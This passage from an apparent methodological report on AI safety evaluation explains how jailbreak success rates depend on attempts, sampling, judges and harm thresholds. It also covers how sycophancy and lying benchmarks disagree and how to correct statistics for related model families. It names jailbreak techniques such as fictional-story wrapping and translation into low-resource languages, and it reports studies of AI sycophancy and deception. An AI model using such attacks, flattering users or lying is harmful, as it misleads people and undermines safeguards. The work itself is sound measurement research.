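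Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that mixed the two. One attack had a success rate of 89% and the other 31%, but the first was scored on the best of 392 answers per request and the second on a single answer. With 392 tries, even a 1% chance per try gives a 98% chance of success. They also sent the 160 requests to Llama 2 7B without a jailbreak, 50 times each at a very random setting, and got at least one answer judged harmful for 83% of them. The best of 17 jailbreaks in the original comparison had reached 88%, though with a somewhat different judge.

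The October 2026 study *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* shows how much such rules can change a result. It tested eight attacks on three AI models with 50 requests. Against Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded 64% of the time, while DeepInception, which wraps the request in a science-fiction story, succeeded 32% of the time. The researchers then allowed both attacks at most five answers per request, fewer than before for the rewriting attack and more for DeepInception, and the rates became 16% and 66%. The rewriting attack also had one starting point instead of five, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

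### Sampling settings

AI models usually choose their words partly at random. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is, and the seed is a number that fixes the random draws. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four AI models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using four temperatures and five seeds. Another AI model, the judge, labeled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model tested, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label over the 20 runs. Some of these changes came from the judge. At temperature 0, where the answers should hardly vary, the label still changed for 5% to 12% of requests.

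This matters more for studying a single request than for comparing averages. Even if the outcomes of a quarter of the 876 requests were coin tosses, the one-try success rate would have a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points from run to run, compared with 3.5 points for 50 requests. Different seeds are therefore interchangeable, though averaging over several is better.

Results from ordinary temperatures can share a curve based on one try, but probably not a curve based on many tries. For Llama 2, Chouldechova and colleagues found that the one-try success rate stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, while the rate over 49 tries rose with temperature. Higher temperatures lowered the chance of success for many requests but gave more requests a small chance, which can produce at least one success over many tries.

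Details of the setup can matter even more. Beyer and colleagues ran the same attack on Llama 3.1 8B with several versions of the software that a competent researcher might use. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and it fell to 47% without the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the AI model). Against Llama 2, mishandling one invisible space character reduced the rate from 91% to 63%. A mistake like this affects only AI models whose input format includes that character, so it can change the success rates of a few models and, with them, the correlation.

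### The judge and the threshold for harm

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* also compared three judges. The first, keyword matching, counts an answer as harmful if it contains no refusal phrase. The second is a classifier trained on human preferences. The third, the AI model Qwen3-30B, rates how specific and convincing the answer is. The table gives each AI model's average success rate over the eight attacks, calculated from the published results.

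| AI model | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 45% | 15% | 10% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74% | 18% | 23% |
| Vicuna-7B | 87% | 28% | 47% |

The judges disagree widely about the rates but rank the three AI models in the same order. This agreement is encouraging, but with only three models it could be luck. The judges' rankings of the attacks differ much more. Translating requests into languages such as Zulu was the most successful attack according to keyword matching, at 96.0%, and the least successful according to Qwen3-30B, at 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's answers to this attack and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English, which is a good reason to leave keyword matching out of the set.

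Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of a judge's mistakes on a one-try rate. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of harmful answers that the judge correctly calls harmful, and FPR the share of harmless answers that it wrongly calls harmful. The expected observed rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

If TPR and FPR are the same for every AI model, the observed rate is a straight-line function of the true one. The mistakes then shrink a regression slope to TPR − FPR times its true value but don't change the underlying correlation.

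A judge whose mistakes differ between AI models is a more serious problem. In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, two AI models both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of each one's answers. For the first model, TPR is 0.76 and FPR is 0.16, so the observed success rate is 46%. For the second, they are 0.90 and 0.30, so the observed rate is 60%. If a judge is more likely to score capable AI models' answers as successes because those answers are fluent, capability will appear to raise the risk even when it has no effect.

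Beyer and colleagues found such differences when they had two widely used judges score almost 5.3 million answers from 25 AI models under ten attacks. One judge's scores consistently gave higher attack success rates, but the gap varied, reaching 24 percentage points for some AI models and 25 for some attacks. The researchers had no human labels for these answers, so they could not tell which judge was more accurate.

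One comparison of OpenAI's o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 313 harmful requests, had both automated and human labels. The automated judge rated 87.5% of o1's answers safe and 78.9% of Claude's, a significant difference (p ≈ 0.004). Human labelers rated 92% and 90% safe, which is not a significant difference (p ≈ 0.38). The judge's figure was about 11 points below the human one for Claude, but only about 4.5 points below it for o1. Beyer and colleagues recommend checking about 100 answers by hand for each new attack or defence. For a study of correlates, the check should cover AI models at both ends of the capability range.

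Judges can also give different verdicts on the same response. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) judged the results of several attacks ten times and counted a success only if all ten verdicts were "harmful". This lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with a single verdict, but did not lower them when the judge's temperature was set to 0. They used only ten requests, so the exact figures are uncertain, but fixing the judge's temperature takes no extra work.

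The chance of a false positive also grows with repeated attempts. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of a hundred such answers. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Llama 2 answered 50 unaltered requests 100 times each. Keyword matching found at least one success for every request, the Qwen3-30B judge for half, and an informal human check for about 42%.

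The threshold for harm is partly a matter of definition. Qwen3-30B's instructions come from StrongREJECT, a benchmark that scores an answer from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0. Any other answer scores (s + c − 2) / 8, where s and c are ratings from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is. The study counts scores above 0.5 as successes, so an answer rated 3 on both just fails. A slightly different cutoff is an arbitrary choice if it barely changes the ranking of AI models. Counting every partly harmful answer changes what is measured, from how often an attacker gets real help to how often safeguards fail at all. In Niloy and Rahaman's data, that change reversed the sign of the correlation with size.

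For a claim about jailbreaks, the options could be sorted as follows.

| Analytic choice | Can share a curve | Need separate curves |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | random subsets of one benchmark | different kinds of harm |
| Attempts | similar numbers, such as 10 and 12 | one try and best of many |
| Sampling settings | seeds; ordinary temperatures with one try | temperatures with many tries; with and without a system prompt |
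| Judge | judges with the same definition of harm and similar, checked accuracy on all the AI models | judges with different definitions |
| Threshold | nearby cutoffs that give almost the same ranking | any harmful content and substantial help |

### Three kinds of sycophancy

Researchers use the word "sycophancy" for several behaviours. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and found that 44 covered giving in to a user's factual error, 30 covered agreeing with opinions, 12 covered praising the user and 11 covered endorsing the user's emotions, with some papers covering more than one. Of the 106 experts they surveyed, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems, but the experts disagreed about which behaviours count, especially when an AI model only softens its feedback or avoids criticism.

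Tests of these behaviours can give opposite results for the same AI models. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three open AI models at successive stages of training. SycEval measures how often a model drops a correct answer when the user objects. The Perez test measures agreement with the user's opinions. ELEPHANT, a benchmark by Cheng, Yu and colleagues, measures how much a model overprotects the user's self-image, for example by validating bad behaviour. The table shows the scores before and after chat training. Higher scores mean more sycophancy.

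| AI model | Yielding on facts (SycEval) | Agreeing with opinions (Perez) | Protecting self-image (ELEPHANT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% → 42.6% | 71.4% → 91.7% | 41.2% → 74.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% → 67.9% | 71.6% → 93.5% | 52.9% → 86.8% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% → 45.7% | 72.1% → 93.5% | 47.5% → 74.0% |

In all three, chat training was associated with less yielding on facts and more of the other two behaviours. AI models without chat training often give incoherent answers, which makes the starting scores less trustworthy. But the split also appears later in training. Between the first stage of Tülu 3's chat training and its final version, agreement with opinions rose by 8.7 points while yielding on facts fell by 5.2. A curve that pooled these tests could easily show no effect of training, even though training is clearly associated with each.

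Rankings of finished AI models can conflict as well. Ye and colleagues note that *SycEval* ranks Gemini as the most sycophantic AI model it tested, while *ELEPHANT* ranks it as the least. The conflict may be smaller than it seems, because the two benchmarks may have tested different versions of Gemini, and the sycophancy rates of the three AI models in *SycEval* ranged only from 56.7% for ChatGPT to 62.5% for Gemini.

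Those totals also include changes from a wrong answer to a right one. SycEval reported a total sycophancy rate of 58.2%, of which 43.5 percentage points were changes to a right answer and 14.7 were changes to a wrong one. An AI model that accepts valid corrections would look sycophantic on the total, so an analyst interested in whether models yield on facts should count only changes to a wrong answer, as Yang and colleagues did.

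In two comparisons across AI models, different measures of sycophancy were only weakly or moderately correlated. Syco-bench tests whether an AI model sides with the user in an argument, mirrors the user's position, favours ideas attributed to the user, and plays along with delusions, and it reports generally weak relationships between the four measures. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* found a correlation of only 0.51 between an AI model's sycophancy rate and its regression rate, two measures of how opinions affect its answers. Both rates fall as model size increases, so they might give similar results for size but different results for another trait.

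People also distinguish these behaviours. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) found that three related factors fit people's ratings of AI answers better than a single factor. Ye and colleagues describe the three as uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement.

Even within one kind of sycophancy, the analyst has to decide which questions to count. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) separates giving up a correct answer from deferring on a question the model had already got wrong. A rate that includes both partly measures ignorance, which is likely to fall as capability rises. The wording and format of the questions also matter. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites findings that phrasing the user's view as a question instead of a statement substantially changes measured sycophancy, and that switching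 between multiple-choice and open-ended questions shifts safety scores by 5 to 20 points.

Judges of sycophancy need the same checks as judges of jailbreaks. On 50 human-labelled answers, the judge in *PersistBench* (2026) matched the human labels for acceptability 78% of the time. Its kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.54.

Using the same judge for two measures can also make them look more closely related than they are. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found a correlation of 0.40 between sycophancy and untruthfulness in 8,830 answers from Gemini models. One judge gave both scores in the same step, so it could have given worse scores on both to answers that seemed bad overall. The paper therefore does not treat the link as independently confirmed.

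### Misbehaviour scenarios

Tests of misbehaviour such as MASK, MACHIAVELLI and AgentHarm cover even more varied behaviour. In *Lies We Can See*, MASK scores were almost unrelated to success at deceiving other players, although this result comes from only 12 AI models, which is too few to be conclusive.

A separate curve for each test is safer until someone shows that two of these tests agree across a larger group of AI models. Even a single test can need two curves. In MASK, for example, the share of lies among all questions measures how often users would encounter a lie in such situations, while the share among questions where the AI model has a belief measures how readily it contradicts that belief.

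### Eight safety benchmarks, two or three factors

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of whether safety benchmarks agree. Two independent researchers and two at the UK AI Security Institute collected answers from 192 AI models to more than 5,000 questions in eight benchmarks. Five of the benchmarks contain harmful requests. The other three test truthfulness, harm in health contexts, and whether an AI model wrongly refuses harmless requests that look harmful.

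Item response theory comes from educational testing. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. Here the test-takers are AI models, and a "correct" answer is the one the benchmark rewards, usually a refusal. The probability that AI model m gives the correct answer to question j is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−aⱼ(θₘ − bⱼ))),

where θₘ is the AI model's ability, bⱼ is the question's difficulty and aⱼ is its discrimination, which measures how sharply the question separates safer AI models from less safe ones. An AI model one unit above a question's difficulty answers correctly 88% of the time if a is 2, but only 62% of the time if a is 0.5.

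The researchers estimated each AI model's ability separately for each benchmark. They then used factor analysis on the 134 models with complete scores to look for a few hidden traits that could explain the correlations between these abilities. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

| Factor | Benchmarks | Correlation between benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
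| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB; OR-Bench-Hard in reverse | 0.89 for HarmBench and SORRY-Bench |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | 0.52 |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | 0.58 |

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench are good candidates for a shared curve, since both measure refusal of harmful requests and rank AI models similarly. TruthfulQA needs its own curve, because truthfulness is almost unrelated to refusal strictness (a correlation of 0.01). Benchmark labels are a poor guide to these groupings, since all five harmful-request benchmarks are labelled as tests of refusal, but AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer loaded on other factors.

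Models score higher on OR-Bench-Hard when they answer harmless requests, and its correlations with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench lie between −0.67 and −0.77. AI models that refuse more harmful requests therefore tend to refuse more harmless ones. A trait associated with high HarmBench scores may correlate with caution in general, so a second specification curve, for over-refusal, would help interpret the result. Averaging scores from the two kinds of benchmark would cancel much of what they measure.

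Some of the statistical criteria supported two factors and others three, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues are confident only that there are "at least two". The two contextual-harm benchmarks are the only ones scored by matching strings of text, so the third factor could partly reflect the scoring method. The study does not include tests of sycophancy or of lying under pressure, so its results cannot show how to pool those tests.

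### What unreliable measures do to a correlation

Two measures of the same behaviour can still give different correlations if one is noisier. Reliability is the share of the variance in a measure that comes from real differences between AI models and not from random error. Random error weakens, or attenuates, a correlation:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the trait × reliability of the risk measure).

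Suppose capability and attack success have a true correlation of 0.6, and the capability score has a reliability of 0.9. If the attack success rate has a reliability of 0.5, the expected correlation is 0.6 × √(0.9 × 0.5), or 0.40. If its reliability is also 0.9, the expected correlation is 0.54. With 20 AI models, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant, so a researcher would probably report a correlate with the more reliable measure but not with the other.

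The number of requests has a large effect on reliability. If true success rates average 30% and have a standard deviation of 10 points across AI models, a test with 50 requests has a random error of about 6.5 points, so its reliability is roughly 10² / (10² + 6.5²), or 0.70. With 500 requests it would be 0.96. If the standard deviation across models is only 5 points, 50 requests give a reliability of 0.37.

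An analyst can estimate reliability by running the whole test twice and correlating the two sets of scores across AI models. Reliability also depends on the judge. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues repeated their tests, the typical AI model's verdicts changed on 2.8% of questions in Do-Not-Answer but on 25% in TruthfulQA, whose scoring is sensitive to small changes in wording. Repeat runs can also reveal that a developer or host has changed an AI model without changing its name. One AI model's verdicts changed on 33.6% of TruthfulQA questions over two months, compared with the roughly 2.0% expected from ordinary variation.

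Attenuation also affects the check on whether two risk measures agree. If both have a reliability of 0.7, their correlation will be only about 0.7 even if they measure the same thing. The correlation of 0.51 between the two sycophancy measures could therefore mean that they measure different behaviours, that they are noisy, or both.

Dividing an observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities corrects for attenuation, so 0.40 becomes 0.60 again. But the confidence interval widens by the same factor, so the correction cannot make a non-significant result significant. The correction also assumes random errors. If a judge is systematically harsher on capable AI models, it makes the false correlation larger.

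## Allowing for AI models that are related

Counting related AI models as independent makes the evidence for a correlation look stronger than it is. The invented table has this problem, since half of its AI models are Herons. Random measurement error, by contrast, usually makes the correlation itself look weaker than it is.

AI models can be related in several ways. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, teaches an AI model to predict text and produces a base model. A developer may build several products on one base model, and outsiders can download open base models and fine-tune them into many more. Distillation trains one AI model on the answers of another, so AI models from different developers can also share traits. Even AI models with no such connection may have learned from the same web pages and public sets of safety examples. In all these cases, whatever raised or lowered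 one AI model's attack success rate probably had a similar effect on the AI models related to it.

### The same problem in biology

Biologists have long had this difficulty when comparing species. Felsenstein (1985), in *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*, imagined testing whether brain size rises with body size across eight species that form four pairs of close relatives. The two species in each pair inherited nearly the same brain and body sizes from a recent ancestor, so the data contain only about four independent points. An ordinary regression would use six degrees of freedom (eight points minus two estimated quantities), but the right number is closer to two.

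Felsenstein's worst case has 40 species in two groups of 20 close relatives. In simulated data, brain and body size changed independently of each other, but the two groups happened to drift apart in both. A regression on all 40 species gave a significant slope, although neither group had a significant trend. The slope came from the difference between the two group averages, and a straight line always fits two points. Felsenstein calculated that the number of independent points was "more nearly 3 than 40".

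Using ranks instead of raw values doesn't correct for relatedness. A Spearman correlation on the same 40 species was also nearly significant (p < 0.065). Random sampling doesn't correct for it either. If a leaderboard lists a hundred fine-tuned versions of one base model and a hundred of another, a random sample of fifty is still effectively a comparison of two base models.

Felsenstein proposed comparing relatives with each other. The difference between two sister species depends only on what happened after they split, so it is independent of the difference between another pair of sisters. Repeating this down the family tree turns n species into n − 1 independent contrasts. For AI models, the analyst would compare the difference in capability between two siblings with their difference in attack success. The full method needs the whole tree, the length of every branch, and a statistical description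 of how traits change along the branches. Developers rarely publish enough to draw such a tree, and distillation can join separate branches, which a tree does not allow.

A student suggested a simpler method to Felsenstein that uses only pairs certain to be close relatives, such as two seals or two bats. The analyst counts the pairs in which both traits differ in the same direction. With one pair of sibling models from each of six families, the result is significant only if all six pairs agree (p = 0.03). With five pairs, full agreement gives p = 0.06.

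Ancestry would not matter if a trait responded immediately to current conditions. For AI models, this would mean the latest safety training determines how easily a model can be jailbroken, regardless of its base model.

### Twins and same-recipe pairs

In October 2026, Chang, Kuo and colleagues showed in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* that the base model does matter. They took 75 base models with 1 billion parameters each, which another project had pretrained on 25 data recipes, three times per recipe. A data recipe is a collection of text and the choices made in filtering and mixing it. The three runs on a recipe differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the text. The researchers gave every base model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, to produce 150 AI models.

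Each AI model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. Its vulnerability to a prompt is the share of its coherent answers that were not refusals. For each pair of AI models, the researchers correlated these vulnerabilities across prompts and corrected the correlation for random error.

| Pair | What the two AI models share | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Twins | the base model | 0.984 |
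| Same-recipe pair | the pretraining data, but not the run | 0.811 |
| Cross-recipe pair | neither | 0.779 |

Twins agreed more closely than same-recipe pairs in all 25 recipes. The gap also appeared at 150 and 300 million parameters, with a different set of safety data, and in answers that the researchers labelled by hand. Pretraining a base model again from its own seed gave a correlation of only 0.844, because tiny differences in how the hardware calculates are enough to change the outcome of a run. An analyst therefore can't treat two runs as one AI model just because their settings match.

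Even unrelated pairs reach 0.779 because some prompts defeat nearly every AI model and others defeat almost none, so any two AI models will agree to that extent. A study of correlates depends instead on whether related AI models also have similar average success rates, and there the pattern is different. The data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance in how often jailbreaks worked, the particular pretraining run for another 32%, and the order of the safety examples for the remaining 19%.

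These shares imply that the average rates of two twins correlate at about 0.81 (49% plus 32%), and those of two separate runs on the same data at about 0.49. Two twins therefore count as little more than one independent AI model, and two runs on the same data count as somewhere between one and two. The independent unit is roughly the pretraining run when the question is which jailbreaks work, but the data recipe is a safer choice when the question is how often they work. The percentages are imprecise, with a 95% interval for the recipe's share that runs from 12% to 70%. Chang and colleagues also gave all 150 AI models the same kind of safety training, so their figures leave out the similarity that comes from a developer's own safety methods.

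The study also found that an AI model's average vulnerability typically differed from its recipe's average by 3.4 percentage points, about as much as the recipes differed from each other. Comparing two recipes using one AI model from each put them in the wrong order 23.4% of the time. Running the jailbreaks again on the same AI models would not reveal this noise, because it would give nearly the same results and the same wrong order.

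### Relatives from different developers

AI models from different companies can be related. On one leaderboard, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) write in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that they know of no publicly stated relationship between the two. An analyst who groups AI models by developer would count them as independent.

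Behaviour can help uncover such relationships. *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) applies a method from genetics, treating the start of a text as a gene and each possible continuation as a variant of that gene. AI models that often continue the same texts in the same way count as close relatives. The method reproduced the known family tree of five AI models descended from Mistral and broadly recovered the families among 111 open and 45 closed AI models. It needs only about 4,000 short queries per AI model, but the estimated distances between AI models are slightly biased for closed ones.

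Vulnerability to jailbreaks can also show which models are related. Chang and colleagues used only vulnerabilities to match each of 75 AI models to its copy, and they were right every time. With 50 random prompts, they were right 98% of the time. They have shown this only for copies with the same safety training, so a heavily fine-tuned descendant might be harder to recognize.

AI models that are not known to be related also make similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared 349 AI models on one leaderboard and 71 on another. On the first, when two AI models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. On the second, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On the first leaderboard, sharing a company raised the rate by about 7 percentage points and sharing an architecture by about 8. *LLMs and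 the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes a question on which all 37 AI models tested chose the same wrong answer out of nine.

Two AI models from the same family are often only modestly more similar than two from different families. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, trained simple classifiers to predict whether a statement is true from the internal activity of 15 open AI models. The classifiers' errors had an average correlation of 0.36 for two AI models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. With another type of classifier, the figures were 0.42 and 0.35.

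*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports much higher correlations, 0.74 to 0.82, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. It suggests overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architecture as causes. But part of the correlation arises because each model's error is its forecast minus the same outcome, so even unrelated forecasters would have correlated errors.

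Similarity among AI models is a problem for estimating a slope only when it is uneven, because similarity that all models share equally moves every attack success rate by the same amount. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even across companies and architectures, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend. Both studies looked at mistakes on questions, not at attack success, so the trend may not extend to jailbreaks. If it does, the upper end of the capability scale contains fewer independent data points than it seems to.

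The same overlap limits what an analyst gains from using several AI models as judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine AI models from seven families classify how pairs of sentences relate. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes carried about as much information as two independent votes (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2). When several such judges call an answer harmful, they may all be making the same mistake.

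### How much information a table holds

A similar formula applies to a regression slope. According to Cameron and Miller (2015), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference*, an ordinary regression understates the variance of a slope by a factor of approximately

1 + (m − 1) × ρx × ρe,

where m is the number of AI models in each family. ρx is the correlation between the trait values of two AI models from the same family. ρe is the correlation between their residuals, the parts of their risk scores that the regression does not explain.

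Suppose a table has six families of five AI models, with ρx = 0.7 and ρe = 0.8. The factor is 1 + 4 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 3.24. The true standard error is therefore √3.24 = 1.8 times the reported one, and the thirty AI models provide as much information as 30 / 3.24, or about nine, independent ones.

Adding more AI models from the same six families would barely help. Sixty AI models provide as much information as 9.9 independent ones if they come from six families of ten, compared with 18.5 if they come from twelve families of five. Uneven family sizes reduce the information further. Cameron and Miller give a version of the formula that accounts for this by adding the variance of the family sizes, divided by their average, to m − 1. If one family has fifteen AI models and five have three each, the thirty provide only as much information as about five and a half independent ones.

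The loss also depends on the trait, because the factor exceeds 1 only if ρx and ρe are both above zero. If every family has a small, a medium and a large member, ρx for size is close to zero and the ordinary standard error is roughly right. Fine-tuned versions of one base model are all the same size, so ρx is 1. If their residuals correlate at 0.81, as the twins' average rates do, ten of them provide about as much information as 1.2 unrelated AI models.

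The table applies the formula to three correlations from the literature. Ren and colleagues reported two of them, one for sycophancy and one for jailbreaks written by an AI model. *The MASK Benchmark* reported the third, between training compute and lying. The table assumes groups of equal size and ρe = 0.8, and bases the degrees of freedom on the number of groups instead of the number of AI models.

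| Reported correlation | AI models and groups | p if all are independent | p if ρx = 0.2 | p if ρx = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability and sycophancy, +0.67 | 26 from 8 developers | below 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.02 |
| Capability and jailbreak success, +0.43 | 26 from 8 developers | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Compute and lying, +0.60 | 27 from 5 families | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

The values of ρx and ρe are assumptions, so these p-values are rough. The sycophancy result looks fairly secure, while the jailbreak result is no longer significant in either case. The result on lying depends on how much training compute varies within families. Families usually include models of several sizes, so it probably varies a good deal, which favours the lower value of ρx. The first two rows are somewhat optimistic, because eight of the 26 AI models belong to the Qwen-1.5 series.

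### Corrections and their limits

The usual correction is to cluster standard errors by family. A regression's standard error is calculated from each row's residual multiplied by the distance of its trait from the average. The ordinary formula treats these products as unrelated, while the clustered one sums them within each family before squaring, so products with the same sign add more to the standard error. Clustering requires no assumption about how similar models in the same family are, but it needs many families. Cameron and Miller report simulations in which a test that should produce 5% false positives produced 11.5% with six groups and, in a different set-up, 20.8% with five.

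MacKinnon (2026), in *When Can We Trust Cluster-Robust Inference?*, prefers a version based on the jackknife. The analyst leaves out one family at a time, recalculates the slope, and computes

standard error = √[(G − 1)/G × Σ(b₍g₎ − b)²],

where G is the number of families, b the slope from all the data, and b₍g₎ the slope without family g. MacKinnon compares the result with a t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom. The jackknife reduces false positives but doesn't eliminate them. With five groups, in the simulation that had given 20.8%, it gave 13.8%.

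The invented table shows how much the method can matter. Its slope is −0.50 with all six AI models, −0.63 without the Plovers, −0.59 without Wren and +0.09 without the Herons. The ordinary standard error is 0.21, the usual clustered one is 0.25, and the jackknife gives 0.50. The 95% confidence interval is −1.09 to +0.09 with the ordinary standard error. With the jackknife and only three families, it is −2.6 to +1.6, which is too wide to tell us much about the slope.

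Leaving out one family at a time is useful even when the standard error is unreliable, because it shows which family the result depends on. Yax and colleagues tested predictions of benchmark scores in the same way, training on all families but one and predicting the scores of the one left out. An analyst can also anticipate this dependence without looking at the risk scores. MacKinnon recommends calculating each family's partial leverage, which is its share of the variation in the trait after adjusting for the control variables. The Herons account for 73% of this variation in capability, while an equal share would be 33%. But slopes that stay stable when any one family is removed don't prove that a finding is sound, because a confounder that affects every family would remain.

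The RobustiPy software can bootstrap whole families, which keeps related models together. With six families, however, only 462 different draws are possible. MacKinnon notes that the draws also differ in size when the families do, and that this bootstrap often performs poorly in simulations. The wild cluster bootstrap often works better. It keeps every family in the sample and reverses the sign of all the residuals in randomly chosen families. But five families allow only 2⁵ = 32 patterns of signs, in 16 mirror-image pairs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is about 0.06 if ties count in full.

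An analyst can also adapt the ordinary permutation test by shuffling trait values between whole families. This suits a trait with one value per family, such as average capability. If k families have distinct values, there are k! ways to assign the values to the families. The real assignment is one of them, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/k!. A two-sided test doubles this minimum because equally extreme results in the other direction also count.

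| Families | Possible assignments | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 24 | 0.083 |
| 5 | 120 | 0.017 |
| 6 | 720 | 0.003 |

With four families, even a perfect relation cannot be significant. With five, the result is significant only if the real assignment is one of the two most extreme out of 120. Instead of doubling the p-value, some analysts count the assignments whose correlation is at least as far from zero in either direction. With ranks or evenly spaced values, the smallest possible p-value is still 2/k!, because reversing the order gives an equally strong correlation with the opposite sign. With unevenly spaced values, it can fall to 1/k!, or 0.042 for four families, so the analyst should choose the rule before seeing the result.

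Shuffling trait values within each family allows many more arrangements. Six families of five models have (5!)⁶, or about three trillion. This tests only whether the more capable models in a family are more robust. It also assumes that models in a family are interchangeable apart from the trait, which is doubtful if the more capable ones are also newer. In the invented table, the Herons can be arranged in six ways and the Plovers in two, which gives 12 arrangements in total. Attack success falls with every step up in capability in both families. That is the most extreme of the 12 arrangements, but the two-sided p-value is still 2/12, or 0.17.

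A random-effects regression gives each family its own baseline and treats the baselines as random draws from one distribution. If its assumptions hold, it estimates the slope more precisely than an ordinary regression. Cameron and Miller warn that it depends on describing the similarity within families correctly. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) explain in *Cluster-Robust Inference* that the simple version assumes any two members of a family are equally similar. That assumption is unlikely to hold for AI models, because two fine-tuned versions of one base model should be more alike than the first and latest releases in a series.

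The simple version also assumes that the baselines are unrelated to the trait, which is false if developers with more capable AI models spend more on safety. The distribution of baselines is also hard to estimate from only a few families. Even if an analyst observed six baselines directly, the 95% interval for their standard deviation would run from 0.6 to 2.5 times the estimate.

Keeping one AI model per family is the simplest remedy, but it discards the most data. With six models left, a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to be significant. The choice of models also matters, since six families of five allow 15,625 selections. Averaging the models in each family avoids that choice, but it also compares only families and ignores differences within them. Biologists have similarly analysed genera instead of species. Felsenstein objected that genera are related too, and that they are not equivalent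 categories, since the fly genus *Drosophila* may be as old as the order of primates. Similarly, one AI family may span several years and several pretraining runs, while another is a single base model with a few fine-tuned versions.

All of these methods require the analyst to decide what counts as a family. MacKinnon explains that results are invalid if the groups are so small that related rows end up in different groups, and unreliable if the groups are so large that few remain. AI models could be grouped by base model, series or developer. Fine-tuned versions of one base model clearly belong together, and the twin study suggests grouping separate runs on the same data as well. If the jackknife standard error is noticeably larger when the analyst groups by developer, the larger figure is safer. Even then, the methods assume that errors in different groups are unrelated, which could be false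 if models share safety data or undisclosed distillation links them.

No correction is dependable for a table with fewer than about ten families. The analyst can still describe these AI models by reporting the slope, the jackknife interval, and the slopes with each family left out in turn, but would need more families to draw a firmer conclusion.

### The same families in every specification

A specification curve doesn't solve this problem, because every specification uses the same AI models or a selection from them. In the example of thirty AI models in six families, the true standard error is 1.8 times the reported one, so an ordinary test will be significant about 28% of the time, instead of 5%, when the trait has no effect. When one specification is falsely significant, the others often will be too, because they contain the same families. A thousand specifications could therefore give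 the same false result, and changing the benchmark, the judge or the scale would not reveal the error.

The joint test has the same weakness if it shuffles or draws AI models individually. Doing so breaks up the families, so the simulated curves vary only as much as they would by chance with thirty independent AI models. That range is too narrow, which makes the real curve look more unusual than it is. Drawing whole families, and using the same draw for every specification, fixes this problem, but the limits of bootstrapping a few families remain.

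The type of standard error should not be one of the analytic choices in the curve. In Del Giudice and Gangestad's terms, it is a type N decision, because ordinary standard errors are clearly worse when related models are similar. Whether to group by series or by developer is usually a type U decision, so the analyst can report the joint test both ways. The lower panel can also include a row for each family left out. If the estimates without the Herons all sit at one end of the curve, readers can see that the finding depends on that family, however many specifications support it.

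## A worked example with twelve AI models

This section uses an invented dataset of twelve AI models, in four families of three, instead of the Herons and Plovers of the earlier examples. We test the claim that more capable AI models are harder to jailbreak. Suppose the person asking wants to choose between existing AI models and doesn't need to know why they differ. The analysis therefore has no control variables.

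| Family | Capability (% correct) | Attack success, judge 1 (%) | Attack success, judge 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35, 40, 45 | 56, 60, 64 | 26, 30, 34 |
| B | 45, 50, 55 | 51, 55, 59 | 51, 55, 59 |
| C | 55, 60, 65 | 11, 15, 19 | 11, 15, 19 |
| D | 65, 70, 75 | 26, 30, 34 | 26, 30, 34 |

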